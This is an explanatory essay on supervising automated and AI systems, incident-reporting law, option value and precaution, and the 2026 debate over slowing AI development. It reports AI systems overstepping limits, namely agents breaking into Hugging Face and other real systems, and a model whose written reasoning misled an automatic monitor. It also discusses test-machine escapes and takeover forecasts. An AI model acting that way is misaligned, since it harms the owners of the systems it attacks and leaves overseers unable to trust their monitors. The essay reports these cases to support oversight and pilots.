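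Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks.

The system can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. If engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, a supervisor has no good way to tell which of its decisions are wrong, so Bainbridge called supervising it "an impossible task".

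Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them regular practice on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so training should teach general ways of solving problems. Errors should be planted in exercises rather than in the live system, because operators would stop trusting a live system with added faults. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, since they get the least practice from real failures.

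The first supervisors of an automated system often do well because they learned to do the work before it was automated. A bank that replaces its junior analysts with AI agents may not notice the loss of expertise until its senior staff retire. Unlike the computers of 1983, a language model can answer a supervisor's questions, but its answers may be misleading. For example, Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning misled an automatic monitor.

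### Is a human in the loop enough?

Organisations often promise to keep a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must approve an AI system's important actions. Human judgement can be valuable, as it was when Stanislav Petrov doubted the Soviet missile warning, but many supervisors of AI have less time than he did and no independent reason to doubt the system.

In some settings, agents make decisions too quickly for people to approve each one. Two hundred trading agents that each decide once every four minutes make 50 decisions a minute. If a person needs 30 seconds to check one, the firm needs 25 people checking without a break. Breeden considered it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for everything agents do. A firm could ask people to approve only the largest trades, but it would also need an automatic limit on the total of the small ones.

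Human approval suits biology better than air defence, because a laboratory can usually wait a week before making a new organism and consult outside experts in the meantime, while an air defence crew may have only a minute. Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

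A human in the loop is enough only when the person has time to think, information that did not come from the AI system, recent practice, and the authority to refuse. A reviewer can check all four in a rehearsal with planted errors.

### How reporting makes a surprise into a known risk

A safeguard may contain a failure at one company while others run similar systems, unaware of the danger. If the company reports the failure, the others know what to look for. After OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found break-ins it had not known about. Other developers could then test for the same problem.

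For other companies to test their own systems for the same failure, a report has to describe how the failure happened, including which systems were connected and which check missed the problem. They can't do this if the report only states that an AI agent caused an outage.

Two US states have passed laws that require developers of *frontier models* to make some reports. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is in force, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both define frontier models as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations.

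| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives normal reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
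| Yearly anonymised summary | From 2027 | From 2028 |

New York's shorter deadline helps only after the developer notices the problem. Anthropic discovered in August that one of its models had broken into a real system in January. Even if both laws had covered that incident, neither deadline would have started until August.

Both states exempt individual reports from public records laws. This protects company secrets and details that an attacker could use, but it also prevents other developers from learning from the reports. Anthropic could begin its search at once because OpenAI's admission was public, whereas a yearly summary might arrive months later without the technical details. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.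 That would help officials notice similar incidents in different states, but companies would still depend on the officials to warn them.

### Interactions that the two laws would miss

The laws define a reportable incident in almost the same words. It can be harm from a "catastrophic risk", death or injury caused by a model's theft or escape from control, or a model deceiving its developer in certain ways. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

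California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the attack on Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this omission a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September the state's governor ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026). That month, New York's governor said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI kill switch (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

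Harm that arises between companies is even harder to fit into these definitions. Consider four constructed cases:

- Trading agents at many firms sell on the same false headline, and investors lose $5 billion. Neither law counts a fall in the value of shares as damage.
- Customers' agents withdraw so much money that a sound bank fails. Each agent acted lawfully and with its customer's permission, so no model committed a crime or evaded control.
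- A flawed model causes $200 million of damage at each of six companies. The total passes $1 billion, but only if the authorities treat the six cases as a single incident.
- The imaginary bank's patching agent, fraud filter and customer-service agent together unblock stolen cards. The bank can see the whole chain but has no duty to report under either law, because it did not develop the models. Each developer may see only its own model working normally.

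Both laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government, which leaves out most military uses. Because they define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable" one, a developer could argue that harm from an interaction nobody could have anticipated does not qualify. A court might later decide that someone should have anticipated it, but the developer has to decide within days whether to report the harm.

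Other laws may require a bank or hospital to report an outage to its own regulator, which gets only that organization's account of the failure. Companies can fill part of this gap through their contracts. A bank could require its AI suppliers to tell it about failures and near misses at other customers, and agree to report its own. Both could record the model version, the connected systems and the time of each action, so that investigators can later combine the two accounts.

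## Deciding how much caution is warranted

After listing hazards, estimating what testing missed and adding safeguards, a reviewer still has to approve the deployment, try it on a small scale, wait or refuse. Limited foresight alone does not settle the question, because nobody has ever foreseen all the effects of a useful technology. The argument from limited foresight to caution needs four premises:

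1. Testing and forecasting will miss some of the ways in which the deployment could fail.
2. At least one of the missed failures could do great harm that nobody could undo.
3. Caution would make that harm less likely or smaller.
4. The harm avoided would be worth more than caution costs, including the benefits people lose by waiting.

The first premise is almost always true. A clean test record can't rule out rare failures, and Anthropic accepts that its tests probably still have gaps like the one its 2026 break-ins exposed. But the premise applies equally to a bakery's ordering software and a missile warning system, so a reviewer can't use it to decide which needs more caution.

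Those two cases differ on the second premise. A false missile warning could start a war, whereas the worst surprise for the bakery is probably a delivery of too much flour.

The third premise fails more often than people expect. Delay helps only if someone learns something in the meantime. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that waiting gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. A hospital that postpones an AI system for a year without running a trial may know no more at the end. Waiting for evidence can also be reckless. Kolt and colleagues compare AI regulation with border closures in a pandemic, which work best early, when officials know least. By the time the evidence is complete, the disease may have spread too far for closures to help.

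The fourth premise is a matter of arithmetic where people can estimate the costs, and of dispute where they can't.

### Option value

*Option value* is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, introduced the idea in 1974 for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. If people leave a valley wild this year, they can still turn it into a reservoir next year, but once they flood it, they can't easily restore it.

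Suppose a company expects to gain 100 from deploying an AI agent. There is a 5% chance that the agent has a hidden flaw, which would cost 1,500. Deploying now is worth, on average,

100 − 0.05 × 1,500 = 25

The company could instead run a pilot, which costs 10 and has an 80% chance of revealing a flaw if one exists. If the pilot reveals a flaw, the company cancels the project.

| Result of the pilot | Probability | Gain or loss |
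|---|---|---|
| No flaw, so the company deploys | 95% | 100 − 10 = 90 |
| Flaw found, so the company cancels | 4% | −10 |
| Flaw missed, so the company deploys | 1% | 100 − 10 − 1,500 = −1,410 |

The average is 85.5 − 0.4 − 14.1 = 71, almost three times the value of deploying now. In general, if p is the chance of a flaw, c the share of flaws that the pilot catches, L the cost of the flaw, B the benefit of deploying and k the cost of the pilot, then running the pilot first improves the result by

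p × c × (L − B) − k

Here that is 0.05 × 0.8 × 1,400 − 10, or 46. The pilot breaks even when c is 10/70, or about 14%, so even one that catches only 15% of flaws is worth running.

If the flaw costs only 50, deploying now is better, with an expected value of 97.5 compared with 87.5 for running the pilot first. The company would still come out 50 ahead by deploying with the flaw, so it would deploy whatever the pilot found, and the 10 spent on the pilot would be wasted.

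The calculation doesn't assume that the company dislikes risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that option value has the same form in environmental economics as in the theory of business investment, and that it is never negative before subtracting the cost of learning. Option value is the average result of choosing after learning the truth, minus the average result of the best choice made in ignorance. With a perfect, free pilot, the company would earn 100 in 95% of cases and nothing in the rest, an average of 95. The best choice made in ignorance averages 25, so option value is 70. A pilot that catches 80% of flaws captures 56 of that.

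Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that a decision-maker who ignores the chance to learn will lean too far towards acting at once. They also quote a warning from the original 1974 paper that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way", but does not forbid it.

Few people have measured option value in practice. The OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty justified saving more forest but mattered less than ordinary questions, such as what the forest was worth to the rest of the world. A reviewer should likewise spend most of the effort estimating L, the cost of the flaw, and should count everyone's losses. If outsiders would bear 1,400 of the 1,500 loss, a company that counts only its own share will find it better to deploy at once, by 95 to 85.

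### What a pilot can teach

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish learning that requires development from learning that doesn't. An oil company can find out whether a field is worth developing only by drilling some wells, while botanists can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone cutting it down. The case for deploying an AI system on a small scale is stronger when there is no other way to learn about it, and how much stronger depends on how quickly people learn from the deployment.

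Testing can resolve some uncertainties about an AI system before deployment, but others may remain until people use it. A bank can learn in simulation whether its trading agent sells on a rumour, but it may have to let real customers use a customer-service agent to see what they ask.

A pilot is useful only if its failures stay small. Suppose that in the example the hidden flaw is the ability to spread between animals, and that even a small trial would start the spread. The trial then causes the loss of 1,500 whenever the flaw exists, and its average value falls to 95 − 75 − 10 = 10. That is worse than deploying at once, and both options would have a negative average value if L were much larger. In that case, the researchers would have to learn about the flaw in some other way or refuse to deploy.

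What a firm learns from a pilot also has to carry over to full use. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. It shows that the pilot beats waiting only if the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. The model also shows why rapid progress can favour delay. If the best available AI improves in capability from 100 to 200 but the firm's installed system can absorb only a fifth of the improvement, the firm is stuck at 120 unless it pays to rebuild. Tewari, who works for a venture capital firm, leaves out competitors, which would make waiting less attractive to the firm, and the harm that deploying too soon could do to outsiders.

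### Why irreversibility and scale matter more than novelty

Novelty affects the decision mainly by raising p, the chance of a flaw. People tend to be most careful with whatever is new, but a pilot may be unnecessary even when p is high if a flaw would cause only a small, repairable loss.

Two projects would each yield 100, and each could have the same pilot as before. The first is a new kind of AI assistant with a 20% chance of a flaw that would cause a loss of 50. Deploying it now has an expected value of 90, and running the pilot first would reduce that to 80. The second is a routine update to software that thousands of companies rely on. It has only a 1% chance of a flaw, but the loss would be 15,000. Deploying the update now has an expected value of −50, and running the pilot first would raise that to about 59. CrowdStrike's faulty file was a routine update like this one, and the company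 had no special reason to fear it.

The ability to undo a mistake also changes the answer. If the company in the first example could shut its agent down quickly enough to limit the loss to 150, deploying now would be worth 92.5, compared with 84.5 for the pilot. A working shutdown can therefore replace a pilot, but someone has to test the shutdown.

A familiar action can be irreversible. *Metis AI* (2026), a paper on tasks that resist automation, gives the example of a single keystroke that executes a $500 million trade. It warns that AI systems tend to undervalue the option to wait, because their designers usually treat each decision as a one-off calculation.

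Novelty still deserves some weight, since people are more likely to misjudge L for a system unlike any they have used. That is a reason to look harder for an upper limit on the loss.

### Weitzman's argument about extreme losses

All these calculations need a figure for the worst loss. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, examined what happens when nobody can supply one, which depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger.

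Suppose a loss of 10 has a probability of 1 in 100. If each tenfold larger loss is 20 times rarer, the successive sizes add 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on to the average loss, and the total never exceeds 0.2. If each is only five times rarer, they add 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on, so the total keeps growing as the analyst includes larger losses. It is 1.5 if the analyst stops at losses of 10,000 and 6.3 if the analyst stops at a million.

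Under Weitzman's definition, a distribution has a *fat tail* if the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. Both cases above meet this definition. Even the milder one causes trouble in his model, because harm there grows faster than loss. The same additional loss hurts people more when they have already lost almost everything.

Weitzman expected fat tails wherever people estimate the range of outcomes from limited experience. An analyst who knew exactly how much a process varies could often use a bell curve, on which extreme outcomes are very rare. With limited data, the analyst can't rule out that the process varies far more than it has so far. Allowing for this fattens the tail, and no finite amount of data removes the problem completely. Weitzman's *dismal theorem* states that, if nothing limits the possible damage, the calculated value of setting something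 aside against disaster grows without limit.

An economist has to put a value on the survival of civilisation to get a finite answer. If that value is 1,000 times present consumption, as in an example Weitzman gives, society would give up about 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If the multiple is 100, the same formula gives 33%. Nobody knows the right multiple, so neither percentage is much use for setting a budget.

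William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, criticised both the data and the mathematics. *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009) reports that Nordhaus wanted to combine 22 studies of global warming in a way that would lower the estimated probability of extreme warming. Weitzman thought the remaining probability would still be disturbing. Nordhaus also objected that the formula for human welfare could produce extreme results. Weitzman replied that Nordhaus used the same formula in his own models, so his milder conclusions also depended on it. That reply is fair, but it shows that both men's numbers were fragile rather than that Weitzman's were right.

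Weitzman himself raised another objection, asking whether such a principle would "freeze all progress if taken too literally". He proposed judging each case by how much people know about the limits of the damage. He listed biotechnology, pandemics, runaway computer systems and nuclear proliferation among the few dangers that might have no clear limit, though in 2009 he found climate change more worrying than any of them.

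Most AI deployments are not on that list. A trading agent that can't borrow and has $10 million to spend can lose its owner at most $10 million, and even a crash it helped cause would destroy only part of an economy. A reviewer can therefore begin by asking for a believable upper limit on the total damage. The option calculation works if there is one. Otherwise, the result will depend on a guess, and the reviewer does better to look for a design that creates a limit.

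### The precautionary principle and the risks of caution

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues turn the same concern into a rule. They argue that if people suspect an action could severely harm public health or the environment worldwide, nobody should take it until its proposers have shown with near-certainty that it is safe.

Their reason is that some losses are *ruin*, from which there is no recovery. A gambler who goes bankrupt can't win the money back in the next round. If each project carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin, the chance of surviving about 700 of them is only 50%, however profitable the average project is.

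Taleb and colleagues apply the principle to genetically modified crops, which can reproduce and spread, but would assess nuclear power stations by ordinary risk analysis, because the damage from an accident stays fairly local. Weitzman reached the opposite conclusion about such crops, arguing that natural selection has already tested countless genetic combinations and that few artificial ones would survive in the wild. Both sides take extreme losses seriously, but they disagree about the facts of how far the harm could spread.

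The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected to strong forms of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Every choice carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against all risky choices forbids everything. Strict testing of medicines, for instance, protects patients from bad drugs, but some patients die waiting for good ones. Sunstein thought the principle seems to provide clear guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

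There are also examples from the history of AI, such as the filters that blocked Hugging Face's investigators. Delaying medical research can also do irreversible harm. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, now wants AI development to slow down, but he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Taleb and colleagues answered the charge that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis by limiting the principle to risks that could ruin everybody, which excludes risks such as crossing a road. Sunstein's position is closer to theirs than it first appears, because he accepted a special rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as regulators also consider what the precautions cost.

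Rules for deciding how much caution is warranted help least when both allowing and restricting an AI system could lead to catastrophe. AI that designs new proteins might help someone create a dangerous virus, or it might help scientists stop a natural pandemic. A reviewer must compare the two dangers and can look for a third option, such as allowing vaccine research while barring work on anything that can spread.

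### Resilience or prevention

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies rely too much on *anticipation*, trying to predict and prevent dangers. He preferred *resilience*, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear and recover from them. People can imagine far more dangers than they can prepare for, and they often fail to foresee the one that occurs, but wealth, knowledge and spare capacity help against almost any danger. Forbidding a trial until it is proven safe also prevents people from learning about its benefits and harms.

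Suppose a company fears 100 equally likely and equally damaging failures, and can afford either to prevent ten of them or to build a recovery system that halves the damage from any of them. Prevention reduces the expected damage by 10%, and recovery reduces it by 50%. But prevention is better if the company knows that one of the ten failures it can prevent accounts for most of the expected damage. Wildavsky accepted this, and favoured prevention where people can predict a danger well and know how to stop it.

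Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, applied similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Society should therefore have time to learn from early failures. They recommend reporting incidents, strengthening defences such as cybersecurity and gathering better evidence about how people use AI. They oppose policies that would let only a few companies control powerful AI, partly because everyone would then depend on the same few systems.

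The figures on adoption partly support them. According to surveys Tewari cites, companies have adopted AI quickly, but how deeply they use it varies greatly with their size, industry and management. The advice about relying on a few systems also fits the evidence on shared dependencies.

However, slow adoption protects an organisation only from failures of its own AI systems, not from attacks that use someone else's systems. Hugging Face had not deployed the agents that attacked it, and the hospital that NotPetya disabled had no part in the war in Ukraine. Some uses of AI also spread quickly. Robinhood's agentic trading accounts, for example, did not need one-by-one approval from bodies like hospital committees or safety inspectors.

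Resilience also requires that people survive the first failure and are able to learn from it. Cutting a $10 million loss in half is a large improvement, but a virus that has killed half as many people may still be spreading. Wildavsky's case for resilience is therefore strong for most failures in finance and cyber operations, where people can reverse trades and rebuild computers, but weak for a self-spreading organism or a nuclear exchange.

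### Do unknown harms and unknown benefits cancel out?

Some people object that ignorance gives no reason for caution. A deployment may have unforeseen benefits as well as unforeseen harms, and if nobody knows anything about either, there seems to be no reason to think the harms are larger. On this view, a reviewer should ignore both and decide based on the foreseeable effects.

Even if the two do cancel exactly, this conclusion follows only when nobody can learn more before committing. Suppose a deployment yields 100 plus a surprise, which is equally likely to be a gain of 1,000 or a loss of 1,000. Deploying now is worth 100 on average, just as the objection implies. If a pilot costing 10 reveals which surprise it will be, the company deploys in the good case and cancels in the bad one. The average becomes

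0.5 × 1,100 + 0.5 × 0 − 10 = 540

Tewari proves a general version of this for a firm facing uncertain progress in AI. If the range of possible outcomes widens but the average stays the same, waiting or running a pilot never becomes less valuable, and the value of deploying immediately doesn't change.

There are also reasons to doubt that good and bad surprises cancel out. A hospital or a power grid works because many parts fit together, so an arbitrary change is more likely to disrupt it than improve it. Some harms are permanent, while people can usually get a missed benefit later. The worst possible harm is also often larger than the best possible benefit. An AI filter that improves a missile warning system may save some money and a few minutes of anxiety, but its worst error could kill millions of people.

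None of these reasons applies in every case. If two laboratories offer equally reversible ways to sort customers' emails, a manager can reasonably ignore the unknowns and choose the cheaper one. In medicine, the asymmetry can even favor acting sooner, because a patient who dies during the delay can't benefit later.

### One decision in each field

A reviewer who decides how cautious to be should also write down what would change the decision. Kolt and colleagues found that the main AI laws and guidelines allow for revision but don't specify what evidence should prompt it. They don't think this is necessarily a flaw, since a law can't anticipate every case. But a reviewer of one deployment can be more specific, as four hypothetical cases show.

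Suppose a broker wants to let customers' AI agents trade a small company's shares. A crash would hurt investors, but the exchange can stop trading and the damage is limited. The broker should start with a few agents, cap their combined sales and expand in stages.

Suppose a laboratory wants to measure how well an unreleased model can attack computers. Refusing to test would leave defenders ignorant of what such models can do, just as Goldwasser fears that a pause in cryptography research would leave weaknesses for others to find. But the test could itself cause the harm it is meant to help prevent. The laboratory should run the test only on machines that cannot connect to outside systems, and should give someone outside the testing team the power to stop the work.

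In the biology case, a university team wants to make an AI-designed variant of an animal virus that might spread between hosts. Even a small release would be unsafe, so the team should not make the virus yet, but it can still study isolated parts that cannot reproduce. A doctor who wants to use an AI-designed phage on a patient dying of an untreatable infection should get an answer much sooner, because the phage attacks bacteria and delay could do this patient irreversible harm. A rule based on novelty would treat the two viruses alike because AI designed both.

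An air force might want an AI filter to choose which missile warnings its duty officers see. Delaying deployment won't show how the filter would handle a real nuclear attack. The air force can run the filter alongside the existing system as long as officers still receive every warning from separate sensors. It should refuse any version that replaces those sensors or gives officers less time to decide.

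| Deployment | Evidence for loosening the limits | Evidence for tightening them |
|---|---|---|
| Trading agents | Crashes in realistic simulations need many times more agents than customers use | Most agents turn out to use the same model, or its supplier changes it |
| Tests of attack skills | Outside experts cannot escape from the test machines, and the model stops when its task is impossible | Unexplained network traffic, or messages between agents that should be separate |
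| Altered animal virus | Independent groups using different methods find that it cannot spread, and a treatment works | A similar change made a related virus more dangerous, or weakened a vaccine |
| Missile warning filter | The filter catches planted false alarms for several years, and officers gain time | One filter processes the data from both sensors, or commanders demand faster decisions |

Where harm would be irreversible, the air force or the laboratory should need much less evidence to tighten a limit than to loosen it. A month without an escape from a test machine is weak evidence against rare failures, but one escape proves that the barrier can be breached.

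### The dispute over slowing AI development

The same reasoning applies to the whole industry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, so that society would have "the option to buy time", but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Their position is close to an option-value argument, since the tools would be worth having even if nobody used them.

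Amodei (2026) went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for developers to slow down. His reasons were that AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6–12 months a more capable group of agents that behaves equally badly could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The essay extrapolates this forecast from one incident.

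Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee so they could check its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some forms of cooperation are legally difficult. The third step is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did, and supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach" to pacing progress.

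White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development as safety concerns grow* that major developers backed the call, but policymakers' reactions were mixed. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) agreed on a one-page accord that relies on the industry to police itself. It calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and Trump described it as "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump promised the same day not to "stifle" AI. Trump adviser David Sacks presented the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start". Also that day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's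 models began breaking into outside systems. If accurate, this is evidence against relying on companies' promises alone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI may improve itself without human involvement, and pace the most advanced development. He rejected a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first. Others have wanted development to stop since at least 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models.

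Anthropic has a commercial interest in this dispute. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused the company of hype and of seeking regulation that suits it. A coordinated slowdown could protect the companies already ahead, and he presents it as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage. But it would also delay Anthropic's own products, and the signatures of employees from competing companies show that the concern extends beyond one firm. Outside evaluators are useful partly because they reduce the need to judge anyone's motives.

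The disagreement is largely about the third premise, whether a slower pace would teach people anything. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not deceive people or act as capable agents. He compares studying them to learn about the dangers of later models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A critic could reply that the models of 2026 may be just as poor a guide to those of 2028. Developers could test this by using current models to predict specific failures in the next generation, publishing the predictions before training ends, and counting how many come true.
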